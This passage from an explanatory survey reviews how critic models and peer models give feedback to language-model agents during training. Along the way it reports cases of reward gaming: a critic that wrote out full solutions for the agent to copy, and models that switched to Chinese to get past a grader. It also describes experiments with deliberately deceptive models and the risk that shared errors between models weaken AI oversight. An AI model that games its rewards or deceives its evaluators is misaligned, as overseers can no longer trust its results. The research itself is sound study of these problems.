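On AQuA, the agent did worse with the critic trained by imitation than with no critic. The two-stage critic was best on both tests, although on AQuA it beat the critic trained on later success by less than a point. With the 3B model on MATH, the full method scored 48.6%. Skipping the first stage lowered this to 47.6%, and stopping after the first stage lowered it to 45.9%. The shorter versions may have scored lower partly because they had fewer training steps.

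Judging and advising overlap as skills. When Xi and colleagues used a program to supply the correct verdicts, so that each critic only had to give advice, the two-stage critic still produced the best revisions, apparently because learning to judge had also improved its advice.

### Caddie: paying for results

Verdicts are harder to define for agents that act over many turns, because a turn that achieves nothing visible may be necessary exploration. Polezhaev and colleagues dispense with verdicts in Caddie, the method behind the trained critic that more than doubled a 4B agent's success on household tasks. Training works as follows:

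1. The agent, whose weights stay frozen, starts a task and stops at a randomly chosen turn.
2. The critic reads the episode so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and advice.
3. For each critique, the agent continues from the same point with that critique in view until the episode ends.
4. The critic is updated to make the critiques that led to success more likely.

If the agent continues N times after critique i, the reward for that critique is its average final result:

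Rᵢ = (1 ÷ N) × (sum of the N outcome rewards).

GRPO's formula then turns the 16 rewards into advantages. The main experiments used N = 1, so each critique's reward was either 1 or 0. N = 5 gave similar final results but took more compute.

This is close to the restored-state comparison in Zhang's definition of credit, applied to advice instead of actions. However, each critique is compared with other critiques rather than with no critique, so a harmful one can still get a positive advantage if most of the other 15 do more harm.

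The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from two to four sources. In the version below, the agent searches 20 supplied passages. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the critic, a Qwen3-4B model, only with the 4B agent in the first row, then tested it with three other agents.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Caddie critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
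| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

In the last row, Kimi K3 lost 8.4 points when it took advice from an untrained copy of itself, the clearest case of a peer, and gained 12.4 points when it took advice from a much smaller trained critic. Polezhaev and colleagues found smaller gains when the agents had to search Wikipedia instead, from 0.8 to 6.2 points for the three agents that the critic hadn't trained with.

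An untrained critic can also help an agent with one kind of task and harm the same agent with another. Advice from Kimi K3 raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate at retail customer service from 50.3% to 59.7%, but lowered it at airline customer service from 74.4% to 62.5%. The Caddie critics, though trained only on search questions, raised the airline score slightly, to between 75.6% and 78.1%. The tests included only 40 retail and 20 airline tasks.

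Training the 4B agent on outcome rewards worked slightly better than giving the frozen agent a trained critic, with 49.7% success on the MuSiQue passages compared with 46.9%. Training a new critic with the outcome-trained agent raised that agent's success to 63.6%.

Rewarding a critic for the agent's results can lead it to solve the task itself when the task needs no outside information. In mathematics, the critic began writing out solutions for the agent to copy after a few hundred training steps, and did so increasingly often. The reward doesn't discourage this, since a correct solution that the agent always copies earns the maximum. The critic's success is then weak evidence that it can give advice.

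Polezhaev and colleagues also caution that their experiments don't show that written feedback is better than scores. Showing this would require a comparison with matched procedures and computing budgets. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison. Its 8B agent proposed five actions at each turn in a shopping site, a science simulator and a crafting game, and received one of several kinds of feedback.

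| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7 |
| Written critiques from the agent itself | 10.2 |
| Scores from a model trained on expert episodes | 23.6 |
| Written critiques from GPT-4o | 32.3 |
| Written critiques from a trained 8B critic | 61.4 |

The scoring model and the trained critic both learned from expert episodes, but the critic also learned from critiques written by a stronger model that could see those episodes. It could also suggest an action outside the five proposals, which a score can't do. The comparison therefore favours text feedback, but doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the text itself. Self-critique was again worse than no critique on average, mainly because it cut the agent's shopping score from 13.5 to 1.5.

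### A critic that has seen the answer

Some critics are useful because they know something the agent doesn't. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters on a task where the agent writes a Python function for a simulated user. The first request leaves out important details, and the agent has up to ten rounds to ask about them. It succeeds only if the final code passes ten hidden tests.

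The critic in this method gives numbers rather than written comments, and it can see the reference code throughout. If the reference code treats empty lists as a special case, the critic can tell that the agent needs to ask about them, even though the question may look like a wasted turn to someone who can't see the code.

As in iStar, the critic learns from pairs of episodes, one better and one worse. It starts as a copy of the agent's model, and its score for a turn is

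average over the turn's tokens of log (probability under the critic ÷ probability under the original model),

where both models see the reference code. After the critic's training, the agent generates 16 candidate outputs for each turn, the critic ranks them, and the agent learns to prefer candidates from the top half to those from the bottom half. The agent itself never sees the reference code.

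| Training for Llama-3.1-8B | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Preferences between whole episodes, based on outcomes only | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

SWEET-RL scored 40.4%, matching GPT-4o and beating training on outcomes alone by 6 points. With 1,000 test tasks, a gap that large is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks. Without the reference code, however, SWEET-RL's turn-by-turn feedback was worse than the outcome signal. The written critiques in CAFT also got worse without the answer key, but they still helped the agents.

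A critic needs more than access to the answer. Zhou and colleagues gave the same reference code to an untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge and had it choose among candidate outputs. The judge helped only a little, because its choices depended on the length and format of an output rather than just its usefulness. Training a critic also takes data. SWEET-RL did worse than the outcome-only method with 3,000 training episodes, and better only with more.

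### Critics that go stale

A critic trained on an agent's early mistakes may have little useful feedback to give once the agent improves. For example, the Data Engineer agent might forget to save files early in training, and a critic could learn to remind it. Once the agent saves every file, the reminders are useless, and the critic may have learned nothing about the subtler mistakes that remain.

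Caddie directly tests whether a critic helps more when it is trained with the agent it criticises. After outcome training raised the 4B agent's success on the MuSiQue passages to 49.7%, the critic trained with the original agent added 2.0 points, while the one trained with the improved agent added 13.9. The pattern didn't hold for Wikipedia searches, where the old critic added 4.8 points and the new one 3.7, but the new critic had trained only on the supplied passages.

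Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train both models together in a method called ECHO. The critic starts as a copy of the agent's model, so it is a peer in ability, although it also sees the score of the attempt it reviews. It writes eight critiques of each attempt, and the agent tries again with each one. GRPO then updates the agent according to the new scores and the critic according to the improvement. With scores from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

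log ((1 − old score + 0.1) ÷ (1 − new score + 0.1)).

The critic earns a reward of 0.05 when the agent's score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 when it rises from 0.90 to 0.95. So the critic still has a reason to look for small flaws when the agent is nearly perfect.

The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B. SciWorld is a simulator of school science experiments, and DeepSearch requires several searches to answer a question.

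| Environment | GRPO, no critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

On average, agents scored slightly lower with a frozen critic than with no critic, both for the smaller model and for the 7B model (73.0 compared with 74.1). Training the critic alongside the agent raised the average by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 4.9 for the 7B model.

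Staleness can't explain all of this, because the frozen critic apparently never received any training and may have given poor advice from the start. But two other observations point more specifically to staleness. On WebShop, the agent with the frozen critic did well early and then slowed down. When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to diagnose failures from early, middle and late in training, the most common causes changed in all four environments.

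### When a weak critic is worse than none

In many systems, a critic guides a search and the system keeps the best solution found so far, so bad advice can't erase a good result. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad advice is therefore harmless. They used automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program searches for a good way to build a predictive model from a table of data.

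Du and colleagues gave their system eight rounds to find a good combination of model type, data preparation and settings among 96 ready-made options. In each round, a language model read the results so far and chose the next combination to try. The control picked combinations at random. Du and colleagues measured the final choice by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

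With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. In the worst case, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. In one of these searches, the critic found a good combination in the first round and praised it in every later round, but kept proposing worse ones, while a random search would have used those rounds to explore.

Random mistakes cost almost nothing. When Du and colleagues replaced every choice of a good search policy with a random one, AUC fell by less than 0.005. Systematically bad choices did more harm, but usually only once they made up 60% to 90% of the rounds. A simple model explains the difference. Suppose that in a share q of rounds, the critic's choice is as good as the best of m random picks. In a share β, it steers the search somewhere useless. In the remaining rounds, it picks at random. Over T rounds, this is worth an average of

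T × (1 + q(m − 1) − β)

random picks, so the critic can help only if q(m − 1) > β. A critic that is worth three picks in 20% of rounds but wastes half of them turns eight rounds into the equivalent of 7.2. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the benefit also depends on how the quality of the options varies.

A larger critic reduced the harm but did not reliably eliminate it. A 14B critic's results were all within 0.012 of random search, but a 70B critic still did worse than random search on five of six datasets, by up to 0.031.

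These results come from a setting where a critic could help little, since even a good search policy beat random choice by at most about 0.005. When the 8B critic had 250 combinations and 20 rounds, most of the harm disappeared, and on a document-retrieval task the same critic helped slightly. The experiment also used a single model call to assess the results and choose the next combination, so it can't show whether the text of the critique caused the harm.

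### When does a critique inform, and when does it mislead?

A critique is useful when it tells an agent something true that it doesn't already know and can still act on, which differs from agent to agent. On difficult web-search questions, Polezhaev and colleagues found that the 4B agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from advice on what to search for next. The 27B agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and benefited most from advice to stop and give it. The agents chose when to ask for help, so these comparisons can't prove that the advice caused the difference, but they suggest why a generic comment such as "check more sources" would help the 4B agent but prolong the 27B agent's search unnecessarily.

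The timing of the critic's feedback also matters. In one set of tests on the MuSiQue passages, the 4B agent succeeded 17.8% of the time when the critic commented at step 3 and 30.9% when it commented at step 4. Polezhaev and colleagues could explain only some of these effects. One explanation was that on airline tasks, a warning at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong booking record, but by step 3 the agent might already have committed to it.

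A critique misleads when it contains a false claim or closes off a better option, and the agent trusts it. Polezhaev and colleagues give examples of each from untrained critics:

- A customer wanted to return a bicycle. The agent had correctly found that the customer paid with a Mastercard, but the critic told it to refund a Visa card. The system rejected the return.
- A customer wanted the cheapest flight. The critic told the agent to book a $216 route immediately, without asking for further confirmation, although a $207 route was available.
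- An agent had found the exact title of a paper it was looking for. The critic sent it to check an irrelevant detail about a co-author, and the agent used up its budget without answering.

In the first and third cases, the agent would probably have succeeded if it had ignored the critic. Bad advice is most dangerous when the critic errs in a consistent direction and nothing tests its suggestions before the agent acts on them. Where the environment returns a measurable result after each step, a simple check can limit the damage. Du and colleagues had their AutoML system make its next choice at random whenever the critic's last suggestion failed to improve on the best result so far. With this check, the system's average AUC across six datasets went from 0.0054 below random search to 0.0005 above it, although the check didn't prevent losses on every dataset. A check of this kind can't reverse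 a single irreversible mistake, such as a refund to the wrong card.

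## Can models of similar ability teach one another?

Most of the critics that helped agents had some advantage over them, such as a larger model, the answer key, or training on the results of their own advice. Without such an advantage, it isn't obvious what one copy of a model could teach another. Kimi K3 even did worse when it took advice from an untrained copy of itself.

### What equals could learn from each other

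A model doesn't give the same answer every time. In one test from *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 60 AIME problems with one attempt at each, and 52 when at least one of 16 attempts had to be correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses explain little of the gap. On the nine extra problems, one copy of the model could have a correct solution while another has a wrong one, and the second could learn from the first.

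The copies would have to work out which of them is right, but that may be easier than solving the problem. For example, an agent can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A critic may not even have to check the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* argues that pointing out a missing condition can be enough for the other model to find the answer itself, as long as the comment isn't misleading. Two equally capable agents can also have different information, for example because each has read a different document.

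However, copies of a model also share its gaps. On the remaining eight AIME problems, none of the 16 attempts succeeded, so no copy had a correct solution to pass on. If the copies have all read the same material, their conversation can change how well they use the information they already have, but it can't add facts about the world.

A conversation can also spread mistakes. Suppose three copies of a model go with the majority on a problem that has one tempting wrong answer. If each copy is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 35%. This assumes independent mistakes, which copies of one model are unlikely to make. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that agents give up correct answers to join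 an incorrect majority.

Agents are also poor at working out which peer to trust. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model could see both track records. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. Even a careful model would sometimes choose wrongly, because after 25 questions to each peer the worse one would be ahead about one time in five, but these models stopped testing the alternative long before that. In fuller experiments, prompting agents to explore often worked worse than picking peers at random.

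Ordinary training also gives an agent little reason to help its peers. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, illustrate this with a simple game. In each turn, an agent can answer on its own, which pays R_ind, or contribute a partial idea, which pays a smaller amount, R_col, but may lead to a joint solution worth R_syn. If the other agent contributes with probability π, contributing is worthwhile only when

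(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col.

With R_syn = 1, R_ind = 0.6 and R_col = 0.4, the other agent has to contribute at least half the time for contributing to be worthwhile. An agent that trains with an unhelpful partner therefore learns to be unhelpful too. In longer simulated games, an agent that learned with a fixed partner tended not to cooperate, even though the partner cooperated 50% to 70% of the time. Two agents that learned together cooperated far more.

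Park and colleagues therefore train the agents together. A verifier model, trained on ground truth to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, scores every answer in a discussion. An agent's reward for a turn is the average of its own answer's score and the team's average score in each later turn. In one example, an agent's first answer scores 0.18, and the three agents then average 0.58 and 0.94 in the next two turns. If later turns aren't discounted, the agent gets a reward of (0.18 + 0.58 + 0.94) ÷ 3, or 0.57, for its first answer. A teammate whose first answer scored 0.99 gets 0.84. Every agent gets the same credit for the later turns, so a single discussion doesn't show whose message helped.

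### Rewarding critiques that the group finds helpful

Sui and Hooi try to do without a verifier in their method, CoNL, by basing rewards only on the group's opinions. Four copies of a model, with personas such as a rigorous formalist and an adversarial skeptic, criticise one another's answers, and each copy then revises or defends its own. The copies compare the answers in pairs before and after this revision, without seeing one another's rankings.

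The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to combine paired comparisons, turns each set of rankings into one score V per answer. It assumes that answer a beats answer b with probability

e^(V_a) ÷ (e^(V_a) + e^(V_b)),

and finds the scores that best fit the rankings. The reward for an agent's critiques is then

sum over the answers it criticised of max(0, score after revision − score before).

In one example, a critic spots a counting error, the author fixes it, and the answer's score rises from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic receives a reward of 0.28. In another, a critic attacks a correct proof. The author defends it, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.80, and the critic receives no reward.

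The reward for an answer is its author's final score, and the reward for a final ranking is the share of its comparisons that agree with the majority. The first rankings receive no reward, because otherwise agents could learn to rank answers low at first and make later improvements look larger.

Sui and Hooi base these rewards on the group's preferences rather than on correct answers, so their method depends on the untrained model judging well enough that the preferred answers are usually better. On a subject where the group prefers wrong answers, the rewards would reinforce those answers.

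The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B. In the majority-vote method, agents have the same conversation but earn a reward only for matching the group's most common final answer.

| Test | Untrained model | Majority vote | CoNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 70.5 | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 73.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 67.0 | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| FrontierScience | 43.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
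| USACO (programming) | 10.2 | 16.8 | 19.5 |

Across four models, CoNL beat majority voting in 22 of 24 comparisons. On DeepMath, Qwen3-8B's accuracy during training kept pace with that of a model trained on the correct answers. Rewarding helpful critiques accounts for part of the gain. Without that reward, accuracy fell to 83.5% on DeepMath, still above majority voting, and to 68.2% on AIME 2025, below majority voting.

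After training, critiques led agents to fix 41.2% of wrong answers on AIME 2025 and to change 9.4% of correct ones to wrong ones. At those rates, critique raises accuracy on average as long as fewer than 81% of the first answers are correct. On DeepMath, where the rates were 82.4% and 3.1%, the threshold is 96%.

These results don't show how much any one copy learned, because the CoNL scores are for the answer the group ranks highest after a full conversation, while the untrained model answers alone. Sui and Hooi also trained on the test problems, though without the answers. Although they designed the method for tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, all six tests have checkable answers.

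The reward also has some gaps. The scores are relative, so if all four answers improve equally, no critic earns anything. A critique that makes an answer worse carries no penalty, so criticising everyone is a safe strategy. If two agents criticise the same answer and one of them is wrong, both earn the same reward when the answer improves.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

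Peer prediction doesn't ask anyone which answer is better. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

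log (probability of target given source) − log (probability of target).

With invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Source's answer | Target's probability before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with clear reasoning | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.51 |

Each model serves in turn as the source for every target, and its scores are averaged. A good answer should score well even if some targets are wrong, because someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

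Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. If their background beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately with enough models and experts. But "honest" here means reporting what a model believes, so several models that share a false belief can all report it honestly and score well.

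The score doesn't use ground truth. To test the score in training, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8B Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. Although the expert model had only 135 million weights, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7B judge model's assessment of each answer.

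The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive. This suggests that peer prediction can restore a model's lost honesty, but it isn't evidence that models of similar ability can teach one another something new.

The scores also track accuracy better in some subjects than in others. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. Using a larger expert doesn't help either. The correlation with whether an individual answer was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and −0.16 with a 7B one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can already predict most answers, so the source makes less difference. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, which requires some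 ground truth.

The equilibrium result covers only a model that lies alone. If the source and target give the same false answer, reading one makes the other easier to predict, so the lie gets a positive score. With a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models were deceptive. A 360M expert was more robust, with mixed results only when three of the four models were deceptive.

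### A weak critic and an answer key

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* trains an agent on critiques from a smaller model. If a smaller model can teach the agent, one of similar ability probably could too. The agent writes eight answers to each question, the critic critiques each one, and the agent revises them. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. The agent then learns through self-distillation, as in SDPO, with the critique as the feedback.

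On instruction-following tasks, a 14B agent with a 3.8B critic improved from 61.6% to 68.7%. On multiple-choice science questions, a 4B agent with a 1.7B critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training but ended at 39.3%. The test had 121 questions, so the final gain was about one question.

The filter needs the correct answers, so the obvious alternative is to train on them directly, without a critic. The paper doesn't test this alternative, so it can't show that the critiques added anything. The filter also doesn't require the original answer to be wrong, so a harmless comment on a correct answer passes the first check as long as the agent's answer stays correct.

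Tests without any training raise a similar doubt. Working alone, the 14B model followed all the instructions in at least one of 16 attempts on 77.8% of tasks. Revising after the weak critic's comments raised this to 90.8%. The score was still 88.0% when the researchers reused a single critique for all of a task's attempts, choosing where possible one that had made a correct answer wrong. Much of the gain may therefore come from having another try.

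### Rewarding useful information

Agents with different information do have something new to tell each other. Chen and colleagues built a simple task around this. Two to four copies of a model must choose the best of four options, each of which has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1. The best option has the highest total, but each agent sees only some of the ratings. The training program knows the whole table, so it can calculate exactly how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent has seen and heard. It then adds up

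team surprisal = −Σ log₂ (probability of the correct option given one agent's information),

where the sum runs over the agents. A message earns the amount by which it lowers this total. Suppose only one agent knows that Option A, the correct choice, has a good safety rating. If sharing this raises the probability of Option A from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, each one's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, and the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating it is worth nothing.

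An agent that asks a question earns a reward equal to what a truthful reply would be worth. An agent that invents a rating is penalized, even if the rating happens to point towards the correct option. Agents also earn rewards for correctly adding up the ratings they have heard and for choosing the option that looks best on their information. Almost all of these rewards therefore depend on ground truth, which includes both the true ratings and the correct option.

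Chen and colleagues compared this method, CoSIR, with training on the team's final result in the same environment. They tested the agents on seven other tasks, such as answering questions when the evidence is split between agents. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
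| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR gained three to five points on average, while the outcome reward gained less than two. Agents also communicated somewhat better afterwards. On one task, the share of private facts that the Qwen3-8B agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. Across three tasks and all three models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. But agents withheld information about as often as before, and 85% of conversations still included repeated steps.

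This is good evidence that dense feedback can teach models of similar ability to communicate, though these models exchanged facts and questions rather than critiques. The training works only where a program has access to every relevant fact. In an open-ended task, nobody could calculate how many bits of information a message contributed.

### Credit for beating the first answers

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, give equals different jobs. Three copies of a 1.5B model answer a mathematics problem, and three other copies read those answers and write new ones. The paper calls the second group critics, but they write full answers, so "revisers" is a better name. Each copy trains on a separate set of 7,500 problems with known answers. A reviser's advantage is

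2 × (1 if it is correct, otherwise 0, minus the share of first answers that were correct),

plus a small adjustment that favours short correct answers. Ignoring that adjustment gives these values:

| First answers correct | Reviser correct | Reviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2.00 |

The reviser gets the largest reward for solving a problem that every first answer got wrong, and the largest penalty for getting one wrong that every first answer got right. Known answers determine both its reward and the baseline it has to beat.

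This may change training less than it seems to, because the difference between being right and being wrong is 2 in every row. Subtracting a number fixed before the reviser answers changes the noise in the updates but not, on average, which answers training favours.

The results are consistent with that. The trained team averaged 41.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.9% for an untrained team with the same structure. Training the revisers with ordinary GRPO advantages gave 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference from the trained team's score could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Trained revisers corrected the first group's consensus on 19.6% of questions, and untrained revisers did so on 18.5%.

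Most of the benefit came from the conversation. A single untrained copy scored 36.1%, so working as a team added 3.8 points before any training. The trained first answerers scored 36.7% on their own. They never trained on what the revisers wrote, so the method wasn't designed to pass the revisers' corrections back to them. The full process takes about 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues didn't test whether a single model would do as well if it used the same number of tokens to make extra attempts and vote among its answers.

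### Accurate reviewers that the team ignored

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act on correct critiques. They gave 4,181 competition mathematics problems to teams of three agents, all copies of gpt-oss-120b without further training, and compared two ways of organising the teams. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. In the group discussion, three peers work on one shared answer and must all approve it before submitting it.

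| Design | First submission correct | Correct after retries | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Group discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

Ground truth affects only the results after retries, because a checker reports whether each submission was correct. Both team designs beat the single agent, by at most about two points on the easiest problems and by 10 to 20 on most of the hardest. The group discussion did better than the pipeline, even though its reviewers were less accurate.

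| Measure | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that identified a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repairs guided by a reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a mistaken objection | 92% | 71% |

Out of 100 objections in the pipeline, about 86 would be right, and 29 of those would change the answer. In the group discussion, only 64 would be right, but 60 would change the answer. But mistaken objections would also change about 10 correct answers in the discussion, compared with one in the pipeline. Part of the difference comes from the rules, since a peer in the discussion can block a submission, while the executor in the pipeline can keep its old answer.

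Yang and colleagues tried two ways of getting the executor to act on critiques. The first required it to acknowledge each critique, which it could do without changing its answer. Useful objections changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, less often than in the original pipeline, and accuracy after retries fell to 82.5%. The second placed the critique directly in the executor's working context. This raised accuracy to 86.3%, slightly above the original, even though useful objections changed the answer only 22.7% of the time, again less often than in the original. How often the executor acts on critiques therefore can't fully explain its accuracy.

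A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B had similar results. The pipeline's reviewer was again more accurate than the discussion's, at 88% compared with 72%, but its useful objections changed the answer only 9% of the time, compared with 74% in the discussion. However, the overall ranking of the designs was different.

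## What happens when critic and agent share the same mistakes?

Suppose the Data Engineer fills gaps in the training data with averages that include the test data. This leaks information about the test set and makes the Modeler's results look better than they are. If the underlying model never learned that this is a mistake, any copy of it acting as critic will approve the turn.

Mistakes that the critic and agent share do more damage in training than random ones. Suppose an agent's turns come in ten equally common kinds, and two critics each judge about 90% of turns correctly. The first critic errs at random, approving 90% of good turns and 10% of bad ones of every kind. The second judges nine kinds perfectly and gets the tenth backwards every time. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* subtracts both error rates from 1, which gives the first critic 0.8 on every kind, so the agent learns all ten,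 a little slowly. The second critic gets 1 on nine kinds and −1 on the tenth, so the agent learns nine quickly and learns to do the tenth badly. Training on more episodes averages out the first critic's mistakes but reinforces the second's.

Experiments on single answers are consistent with this. *Checking the Checkers* describes a 7B Qwen model trained on mathematics with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions. Its accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, although Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Another experiment in the survey replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A statistical correction that helps against simpler errors failed here, even when given the true error rate, and only rechecking the keys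 worked.

It also matters whether a consistent error rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. In controlled tests in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a grader that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models got around this grader by answering in Chinese. Graders that consistently accepted wrong answers with a certain pattern made training stall or collapse, because models can learn to produce the pattern. Critics probably make both kinds of error. Even *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which is optimistic about noisy rewards, notes that the errors of language-model graders are neither uniform nor independent.

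### How often will both be wrong?

False agreement means that two models accept the same false claim, so neither raises an objection. Suppose the agent accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the critic accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% for the agent and 5% for the critic, the formula gives:

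| Correlation | False claims that both accept | Agent's mistakes that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% |

False agreement can't exceed 5% because the critic accepts only 5% of false claims in total. With the same two error rates, false agreement can therefore vary tenfold.

A less accurate critic can be the better choice if its mistakes differ enough from the agent's. If a critic had a 15% error rate and its errors were independent of this agent's, both would be wrong in only 1.5% of cases. That is less than for the critic with a 5% error rate at a correlation of 0.3. But if the less accurate critic's errors had a correlation of 0.2 with the agent's, both would be wrong in 3.6% of cases, which is more than for the 5% critic.

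### A lower bound that needs no answer key

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets. Both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims on average, partly because models tend to answer yes. Adjusting for this tendency lowered the figure to 13.3%, of which 9.3 points came from ordinary inaccuracy (the first term of the formula) and 4.0 from correlation (the second).

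Calculating false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share a mistake.

In the paper's example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. Those 6 contradictions show that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%. The other four shared mistakes look just like agreement on the truth. No method can raise this lower bound using the verdicts alone, because swapping which claim is true in those four pairs would leave every verdict unchanged.

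After the adjustment for yes-answers, the lower bound captured between 30% and 78% of false agreement, depending on the test. It works worst on the most consistent models. If a critic never contradicts itself, the bound is zero no matter how many false claims the critic accepts, so a low result isn't evidence that a pair of models is safe.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Choosing a critic from a different developer may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes, according to two studies from 2025. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models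 from different companies. A model whose answers were used to grade the others overrated those weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). In training, when a small model labelled data for a larger one, the larger model gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. These findings are correlations, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar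 to another without also changing its ability.

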